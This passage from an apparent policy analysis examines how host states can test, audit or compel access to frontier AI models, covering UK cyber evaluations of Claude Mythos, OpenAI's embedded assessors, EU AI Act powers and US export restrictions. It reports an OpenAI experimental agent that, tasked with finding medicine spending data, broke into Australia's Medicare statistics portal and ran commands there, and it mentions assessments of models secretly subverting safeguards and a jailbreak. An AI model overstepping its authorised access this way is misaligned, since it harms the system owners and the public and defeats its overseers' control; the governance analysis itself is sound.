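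The developer can end testing early by closing the account, or limit it by declining requests for more access. Often, evaluators run out of time. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A small institute in a host state would face the same problem, probably with fewer specialists and a long trip to the developer's offices.

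Evaluators normally tell the developer what they have found before they tell anyone else. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a security flaw, since publishing it early would help attackers. But the developer also decides what to do about the findings, and under a voluntary arrangement it can release the model immediately, even if the institute advised against it. The host can warn its hospitals and tell its own departments not to use the model, but it would need a law to do more.

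Voluntary agreements can also restrict the last step, publication. Some let a developer request redactions, and some forbid publication on certain subjects. OpenAI says it reviews outside assessments for confidentiality and factual accuracy before they appear. The host government may also prefer not to publish, because the results could help attackers or because its institute wants access to the developer's next model. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill has some reason to word a critical report gently, and readers cannot easily tell whether it did.

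METR has tried one way of making limits on access more visible. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Outsiders have to take METR's word for that, but a host institute could easily include the same kind of statement in its own reports, and a developer's objection to it would be informative.

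### What the UK institute learned about Mythos Preview

The institute's April 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrates what a government can learn from early access. The institute had been running similar cyber tests since 2023. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, identifies this history as the institute's main advantage because it allowed direct comparison with older models.

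The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test, one of which is a set of "capture the flag" exercises. In these, a model has to find hidden data by exploiting a weakness in a system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test single skills, but a real attacker has to combine many.

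The institute therefore also built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover and would take a human about 20 hours, by the institute's estimate. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which is also from Anthropic.

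Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty hardly affects the main finding, because one complete attack is enough to show that the model can carry one out. The success rate also depends on the budget, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit, so the test probably understated what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve. But the test was also too easy in one way, because the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute seems right to have concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, and to have said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

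In the same evaluation, Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

About a month later, the institute tested a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Completing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is better evidence of improvement. A hospital regulator who relied on the April result for Cooling Tower would have been wrong by mid-May. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer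 hold. A host state may therefore gain more from a right to retest after a major change than from a longer first test.

The evaluation reveals almost nothing about Anthropic itself. It does not show who inside the company can run the model without safeguards, how Anthropic chose its early customers, or whether the company would notice if one of them misused the model. The scores would have been the same if Anthropic had kept the weights on an unprotected server. The institute did not set out to answer such questions, and better simulations would not help it answer them. The same applies to its December 2026 test of OpenAI's Astra models.

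### What the home state gets

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably use material they would not show a company.

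These arrangements are still voluntary. The older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under "updated MOUs", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. OpenAI said it would comply with the executive order that set up voluntary government access in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to Allow US Government Early Access to Frontier Models*. A developer can in principle refuse either CAISI or the UK institute, though refusing the US government is likely to harm it more.

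CAISI's access looks similar in kind to Britain's. Both institutes get models before release and versions with fewer safeguards. CAISI's clearest advantages are the classified setting and the number of agencies that can take part. The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST did not list the models or say how long each test took, so an afternoon's test could count the same as a three-month one. NIST described model testing, research and information-sharing. If CAISI can also inspect company records or interview staff, the government has not announced it.

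A host state cannot assume that American testing will cover its concerns. CAISI concentrates on national security and on how American AI compares with its rivals, so a health ministry worried about invented drug doses would have to run its own tests. The host state may not see the American results either. In 2024 NIST said that the American institute would work closely with its British counterpart when giving feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI, but NIST did not mention Britain in its announcement of May 2026.

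### OpenAI's private assessors

The deepest access announced in 2026 went to private organisations. In September, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. The table lists what each agreed to examine.

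| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI selects staff contacts and may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Narrower than METR proposed; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
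| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one used only internally, with raw chains of thought | OpenAI approves staff and further access; no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, studied with Goodfire's tools | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

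These terms include items that no published host-state agreement mentions, such as training data and records of how models behaved in internal use. Apollo also has specific claims to check, including that models have not attempted to subvert their safeguards during internal use. An outside tester could not investigate that claim using ordinary accounts, no matter how many it had.

The limits on talking to staff are the most serious weakness. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who knew that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week might therefore keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster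 that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Even if Apollo hears about the monitor, it may not be able to publish what it learns. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms, which let it use information from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This restriction has a reasonable justification, since an employee can be mistaken and a published error would be hard to undo. But it also lets the company under assessment decide whether Apollo can use an employee's uncorroborated account. As a useful protection, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI also says that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

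Publication is freer, though OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. It may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in more detail than most such announcements. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, keeps editorial control, and will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

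Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, concluded that the programme did not look independent at all. That verdict seems too harsh, since the agreement lets the assessor publish a list of refusals. Some other critics also have a personal stake. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, accused it of quietly walking back Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen access over time. The most important objection for a foreign government comes from thezvi, who welcomed the programme but pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

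Host states were not parties to OpenAI's programme with Transluce or to the White House accord of September 2026, under which OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments. Transluce's full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's committee, and everyone else will get the public report. A host negotiating its next MOU could ask for the unredacted version on confidential terms. That would burden the developer much less than letting in another team of inspectors, and it might suit a country whose institute has only a few staff.

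### When testing amounts to an audit

The UK institute's test of Mythos Preview was independent, produced its own evidence, and was a good measure of the model's capabilities. It was not an audit, because an audit also needs a stated standard, and the test set none for the model to pass or fail.

The institute could have turned a test like this into an audit of a narrow claim without deeper access. If Anthropic had claimed that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a certain kind of attack, the institute could have written its own requests, sent them from an ordinary account and published the percentage blocked. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work based on deep access to non-public information. They are right about claims that concern the company, but an ordinary account can be enough to audit a claim about a released product.

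Apollo's assessment at OpenAI comes closer to an audit than the government tests do, since it starts from specific claims about the company's models and its internal use of them. Whether it amounts to an audit will depend on how Apollo gets its evidence. Apollo will share in selecting the evidence if it receives all the records from an agreed period and chooses which to read, but if it receives a folder of examples that OpenAI considers representative, OpenAI will have made the selection. METR's terms are better on this point because it can set its own priorities and run its own searches within the chosen training run, although OpenAI agreed to only one run.

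Even a rigorous voluntary audit gives the host state no right to audit. The developer can cooperate fully this year and refuse next year, perhaps because the first report was embarrassing. To prevent that, the host needs a statute or a contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audit requirements in public procurement. A useful clause would name the claims to be checked, let the auditor choose the sample, require a new check after any major change to the model, and let the auditor publish a list of what the developer refused to show.

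## When can a host state compel access or an audit?

A host state can compel access if a statute gives it that power and the developer has something within the state's reach that it does not want to lose. In December 2026 the European Union had such a statute for frontier models. Australia had promised one after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, and in Britain a committee of MPs was asking for one. The EU's powers were only four months old, though, and most of the evidence an auditor would want is on computers in another country.

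Europe also has an older, narrower audit right that covers the health ministry's patient records. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that sends personal data to a supplier for processing to have a contract letting it, or an auditor it appoints, inspect how the supplier handles the data. Britain kept the rule when it left the EU. A ministry could use it to check that a developer stores case notes where it promised to, although suppliers often offer a report they commissioned from an outside firm instead. The right covers only personal data, so it would not help the ministry find out whether the model can attack a hospital.

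### How the EU's powers fit together

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

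A developer from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a model on the market. The representative must check that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years, and provide it and cooperate when the AI Office makes a reasoned request. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. This gives the Office a contact in Europe, but the representative may be a law firm that holds the documents and can't see what happens inside the company. The fines in Article 101 apply to the developer, not the representative.

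Suppose the AI Office suspects that an American developer's new model is better at breaking into hospital networks than its documentation suggests. The Office would probably begin with an informal "structured dialogue", which the Act allows before each formal step. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the Commission could send a request under Article 91 for the documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying, such as test results or incident logs. The request must give a purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. A reply under Article 91 does not amount to an audit, because the developer searches its own files and decides what falls within the request.

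Under Article 92 the Office can test the model itself or have the Commission appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this when the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of outside experts. In both cases the Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

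That wording is broad, but it does not mention weights or a version of the model without safeguards. The Commission could reasonably argue that both are "appropriate technical means", and a developer could reasonably ask a court to decide. The Commission also has no express power to enter the company's offices or question its engineers. It can inspect business premises in competition cases, so it could not easily argue that the omission here was an oversight.

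If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk under Article 93. It can also require a developer to comply with its basic duties, even without an evaluation, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that wants to avoid such an order can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. For example, a promise to let European experts test every new version for two years would then have legal force, which it would not have in an MOU.

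Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking duties under the Act, refusing information or answering misleadingly, denying access to a model, or ignoring a measure under Article 93. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and send the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

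The Act's reach is less clear for a model that its developer has used only internally. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer would cite that exemption if one of its experimental agents broke into a European website. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that Article 55 makes developers responsible for systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Article 55 argument is stronger if the agent is a later version of a model that the company already sells in Europe.

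The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the Commission has used its powers, because the Act does not oblige it to announce requests for information and requires it to keep what it receives confidential.

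In the clearest public example of the system at work, OpenAI told the EU authorities about its agents' breach of Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The EU rules did not then require an independent investigation. California, where OpenAI is based, also has a reporting law, but state officials said the breach did not meet its threshold. GovAI concludes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the companies' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

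The Act also gives the EU no right to use a model for its own defence. Article 92 is for checking a developer's compliance and investigating risks, so when the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in European systems, it had to negotiate access.

### The Medicare portal

Australia had no comparable law when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

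Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the direct consequences as minor.

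OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Its email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at a Services Australia address for public tip-offs. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the government was formally informed. The report does not make clear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

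The government was also slow. Staff check the inbox once a day, and nearly 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw the message. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and reported it to the national cyber security centre that day. The news reached the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach, so a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, for example, would not have started to run until August. The company's later experience suggests that fast detection matters at least as much as a deadline. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during testing. He said this had allowed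 it to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. No law required that notice, though OpenAI also had strong reasons to make a good impression at the time.

At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar intrusions at Australian sites. That may well be true, but no Australian official has the power to check it by choosing and examining a sample of the records.

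### What Australia has decided, and what it is considering

Officials ran a rapid review of the incident, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026. The government accepted all of them. It has not released the underlying report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

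A government that accepts a recommendation to consider a measure has not committed to adopting it. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government went further than the review asked in a separate announcement the same day, when it promised to legislate a duty to notify it rapidly of incidents. It has made no equivalent promise on criminal law, where recommendation 8 asks officials only to consider options.

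The promised law would put six obligations on frontier developers that want to operate in Australia, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. A developer would have to allow independent evaluation of its models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, report incidents, publish a safety framework and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these obligations, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute. Because the duties would apply to the company at every stage of development, they could cover an experimental agent more clearly than the EU's Act does.

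No draft bill accompanied the announcement. In September a minister hoped to present legislation before the end of the year, but by November the plan was to introduce it in 2027. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents to the government | No general duty on developers; the government has promised to legislate one | The deadline, and which incidents count |
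| Independent evaluation of models | No duty; the government has promised to legislate one | How much access testers get, and how the law protects trade secrets |
| A regulator with "significant penalties" | The government has promised to create one | The size of the penalties, and whether they reach directors |
| Legal protection for companies that report | The government has agreed to explore it | Whether the bill will include it |
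| Criminal penalties, including a "failure to prevent" offence | The government has agreed to consider them | Whether to create them, and in what form |
| Evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access" | A parliamentary committee has recommended them | Whether the government will agree |

Developers have supported part of this programme. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes reporting as voluntary across the industry. A reporting duty is a small burden on a developer if its competitors have it too. Compulsory evaluation would be a larger burden, so a developer's support for mandatory reporting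 does not imply that it would support evaluation.

Legal protection for companies that report is probably the most difficult choice. It would stop regulators from using a company's own report as grounds for a penalty, so its lawyers would have less reason to delay the report or make it vague. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the parliamentary committee's final report, published at the end of November, favours such protection and would still let regulators investigate independently. That compromise is sensible for a domestic company, but most of the independent evidence about OpenAI is in California, so the company's report may be all that the regulator ever gets. A narrower rule could protect the fact of prompt reporting but not the conduct described in the report.

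The criminal proposals respond to the difficulty of prosecuting under current law. For the main Australian offence of unauthorised access to data, a prosecutor has to show that a person intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised, which is hard when the engineers only asked about skin medicines. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but no court has tested that claim. It also reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

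A "failure to prevent" offence would avoid the problem because a court would consider whether the company had taken reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. Australia has had such an offence for foreign bribery since 2024. In the Medicare case, a court could have asked why OpenAI let an experimental model with reduced safeguards use the open internet, and why it took eight weeks to notice what the model had done. The court would have needed OpenAI's internal records to answer these questions.

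### Britain's missing powers

Britain has the most experienced testers but cannot compel developers to show them anything. On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. It also found no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the AI Security Institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

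The MPs want targeted legislation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, along with new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They think these measures would work only in combination. The committee's recommendations are not binding. By convention the government has two months to reply to a select committee, so a formal response is not due until mid-January 2027.

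A serious argument against giving the institute such powers is that developers might then provide only what the law requires, and only after legal review. They have given it models without safeguards, which is more than the EU's Article 92 clearly requires, partly because the institute cannot punish them. But the present arrangement leaves the institute no recourse if a developer stops cooperating, and in September 2026 a request from Washington was enough to threaten British testing.

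Australia's plan to separate the regulator from the institute is one way to keep some of developers' goodwill. Testers could keep working informally with developers, and the regulator would compel access only when a developer refused. The separation would have to be credible, since a company that expected every finding to reach the regulator would treat the two bodies as one. Even a power that a government rarely uses can improve voluntary cooperation, because both sides know what happens if cooperation fails.

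### Trade rules on source code

A host that writes such a law also has to check its trade agreements, because some forbid it to demand source code, the instructions that programmers write. The most widely applicable clause is Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade pact among twelve countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan. It bars a member from requiring access to source code owned by a person or company from another member as a condition for importing, selling or using the software.

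The CPTPP clause has large gaps. It covers only mass-market software, which probably includes ChatGPT, but it would be hard to argue that a restricted model such as Mythos 5 qualifies. It also excludes software for critical infrastructure. The clause permits source-code terms in commercially negotiated contracts, and its chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a ministry can ask for code when it buys a model.

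More importantly, the United States is not a member, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot rely on the clause for software that their American companies own. Australia's trade agreement with the US took effect in 2005, before clauses of this kind existed. Google DeepMind might have a better claim if its British company, rather than its American parent, owned the software, because Britain is a member.

Canada and Mexico face different rules under the USMCA, their trade agreement with the US. Article 19.16 is not limited to mass-market software, and it protects algorithms "expressed in" source code as well as the code itself. Unlike the CPTPP clause, it has an exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to hand over source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, provided that the code is protected from unauthorised disclosure. A Canadian regulator could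 probably demand code after an incident like the Medicare breach, but a rule that every developer must submit its code before launch would be much harder to defend.

Neither clause mentions model weights, and lawyers can argue either way about whether weights are covered. No programmer writes weights, and reading them does not reveal a sequence of instructions as reading source code does. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a demand for weights is therefore not a demand for source code. A developer would answer that the clauses are meant to stop governments from extracting a company's most valuable secrets as a condition of market entry. For an AI company, those secrets are mainly in the weights, and the software is useless without them. The first reading fits the text better, especially in the USMCA, whose drafters extended the protection to algorithms but only those expressed in source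 code. No trade tribunal is known to have ruled on the question.

The dispute may get more attention than it warrants. Most tests in a government evaluation need an account, a version of the model with fewer safeguards and enough computing time. A host can require all of these without demanding source code, and experts who need to look inside the model can do so on the developer's machines. Both agreements also have exceptions for essential security interests, which a government worried about cyberattacks would invoke. A law that requires "access sufficient to evaluate the model", and reserves source code access for specific investigations, should avoid most of the difficulty.

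### When the company is abroad

Suppose Australia passes its law and another agent gets into a hospital's network in 2028. The regulator asks the developer for the agent's logs, and the developer refuses.

The regulator could start with whatever the company has in Australia. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. A stake in such a project gives a company something to lose, although another firm may own the building, and the building would not contain the logs of an agent that ran in America. The parliamentary committee has recommended licensing large data centres. A licence could carry conditions about access and reporting, but the committee's report does not specify who would need one or who would issue it.

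Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee's early advice in October also proposed giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. That would bind only developers that wanted to train there. The committee noted that frontier developers already see Australia's copyright arrangements as an obstacle to doing so, and a further condition would give them another reason to train elsewhere. The rapid review's recommendation that the government attract research and safety teams from frontier companies is more promising, because staff who work in Australia can be summoned there.

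The usual penalty for a refusal is a fine. Toby Walsh, the computer scientist, doubts that fines work, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". A fine that rises with worldwide turnover, as the EU's does, partly answers his objection. Fines can also be hard to collect. American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, so Australia could seize only the developer's assets in Australia or in another country willing to help. A large developer would probably pay anyway to stay in the market. In that case the threat of exclusion makes the fine effective, so a developer with few customers in the host state has little reason to pay.

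Walsh proposes making the people in charge criminally liable instead. This could influence executives who travel, but extradition from the US normally requires that the conduct be a crime in the US too, and no state can extradite a company.

Exclusion from the market is the strongest sanction most hosts have, but it also hurts the hospitals and businesses that use the model. It does not penalise a company with no customers, office or data centre in the host country. Such a company could have caused a breach like the Medicare one in Australia, because the agent came from a training run inside OpenAI and reached the portal over the public internet.

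All of these sanctions are weaker against a developer that publishes its weights. If a Chinese company released a dangerous open-weight model and ignored the AI Office, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model, and European hosting services might take down their copies. But nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. For this reason, the British committee lists the lack of safeguards for irreversible release among its ten gaps. It also notes that firms in the US and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models, both open-weight and closed.

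The host can still test the model itself, and it can regulate the hospitals, banks and cloud providers on its territory that run copies. But it can no longer get the developer to fix the model or explain how the company trained it.

To get round the problem of distance, the Australian committee's final report suggests that developers training models offshore could meet the evaluation requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. Australia would accept tests done in London or Washington instead of sending its own people, which would suit it because its institute is new and small. But developers give access in London and Washington voluntarily, so the Australian requirement would depend on their continued cooperation with other governments. To make the requirement enforceable, Australia would need a rule for what happens when no partner institute has tested a model, or when one has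 but will not share the results.

A developer may also refuse because its own government has forbidden it to comply. If an order like the one of June 2026 were in force, an American company would risk breaking US law if it gave the AI Office's experts access to a restricted model under Article 92, and would risk a European fine if it refused. The AI Act has no exemption for companies under foreign orders. The company could argue that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent in the legal sense, or at least that the fine should be small. The Commission could still require the company to withdraw the model from the European market, but that would not give the experts access to it.

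## Who decides whether a foreign government may use a restricted model?

A foreign government can use a restricted model only if both the developer and its home state agree. When the EU sought Anthropic's Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, Anthropic offered the model after less than two months of talks. ENISA waited another three months to get it, partly because the US government had barred all foreigners from using it. The formal ban lasted only eighteen days. Since then, the US government has influenced foreign access mainly through informal requests to developers, which it can make and withdraw without publishing anything.

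### The EU's talks with Anthropic

When Anthropic released the first version of Mythos in April 2026, it chose about 40 organisations to receive it, including Amazon, Apple and Google. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) names only one recipient outside the US, the UK's AI Security Institute. By the end of May some British financial institutions had access too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* (2026), but no EU institution did.

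European officials objected because the model was finding flaws in software they relied on, and nobody in the EU's institutions could see the findings. The Next Web reports that the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in its first month with Anthropic's partners, some of them in software that runs European banks and government networks. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access, and the French bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral started work on a European alternative.

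The Commission met with Anthropic four or five times, and in late May its officials flew to San Francisco to press their case. Anthropic made its offer within days, and the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. The Next Web reported that the standoff was over, but an ENISA spokesperson told reporters that the conditions were "still being agreed".

Price was probably not the obstacle. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, one attempt at the UK institute's simulated network attack, which allowed up to 100 million tokens, would cost at most $12,500.

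Security was harder to settle. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that, according to a source close to the talks, the two sides still had to agree on a framework for "secure access" on the European side. Anthropic presumably wanted to know who at ENISA could log in and where the agency would keep the results, since a list of unfixed flaws in banking software would be valuable to attackers.

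The EU had its own security concern about what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reports that the parties had not settled this. Info.sk describes this access as something Anthropic would get in return, but it may follow from how closed models work. If ENISA wanted Mythos to look for flaws in a customs database, it would have to send the database's code to computers run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners.

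The Next Web guessed that the two sides also disagreed about whether ENISA could share findings with member states, though neither side confirmed this. If ENISA could not share its findings, it could do little to protect most hospitals, banks and power grids, because they answer to national authorities.

OpenAI also offered the Commission its own cyber model, and by 11 September ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well as Mythos 5, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A second supplier protects the EU if Anthropic refuses or asks too much, but much less if the US government restricts access, because both companies are American.

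### What Washington did in June

On 2 June, the day after the Commission confirmed Anthropic's offer, the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. It asked developers to submit their most capable models for government testing 30 days before general release. Chatham House notes that the administration had reportedly considered 90 days and cut the period after lobbying. Compliance was voluntary, and the order did not forbid anyone from supplying models to a foreign government. However, it established that American agencies should see a new model before any other trusted partner.

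The directive of 12 June went much further. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lutnick told the company to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and, as Chatham House points out, people defending the networks of US allies.

Besides diversion to foreign military intelligence, the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Officials had reportedly found one, though Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). A jailbreak is a good reason to fix Fable 5, which was open to the public, or to withdraw it from everyone, since American criminals could use the jailbreak too. It is a weaker reason to keep vetted allies away from Mythos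 5, which has fewer safeguards by design.

Anthropic switched both models off for all users. On 26 June the Commerce Department let it supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports. All were American companies and agencies. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 began the same day.

The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved US organisations, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more partners. ENISA had therefore regained access to the public model but not to Mythos 5, the restricted model it had been negotiating for.

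### The legal basis

According to RUSI, the directive was justified by concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to US national security. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 uses the same phrase and lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting such technologies. American export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's country, which is how an order about exports could cover a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

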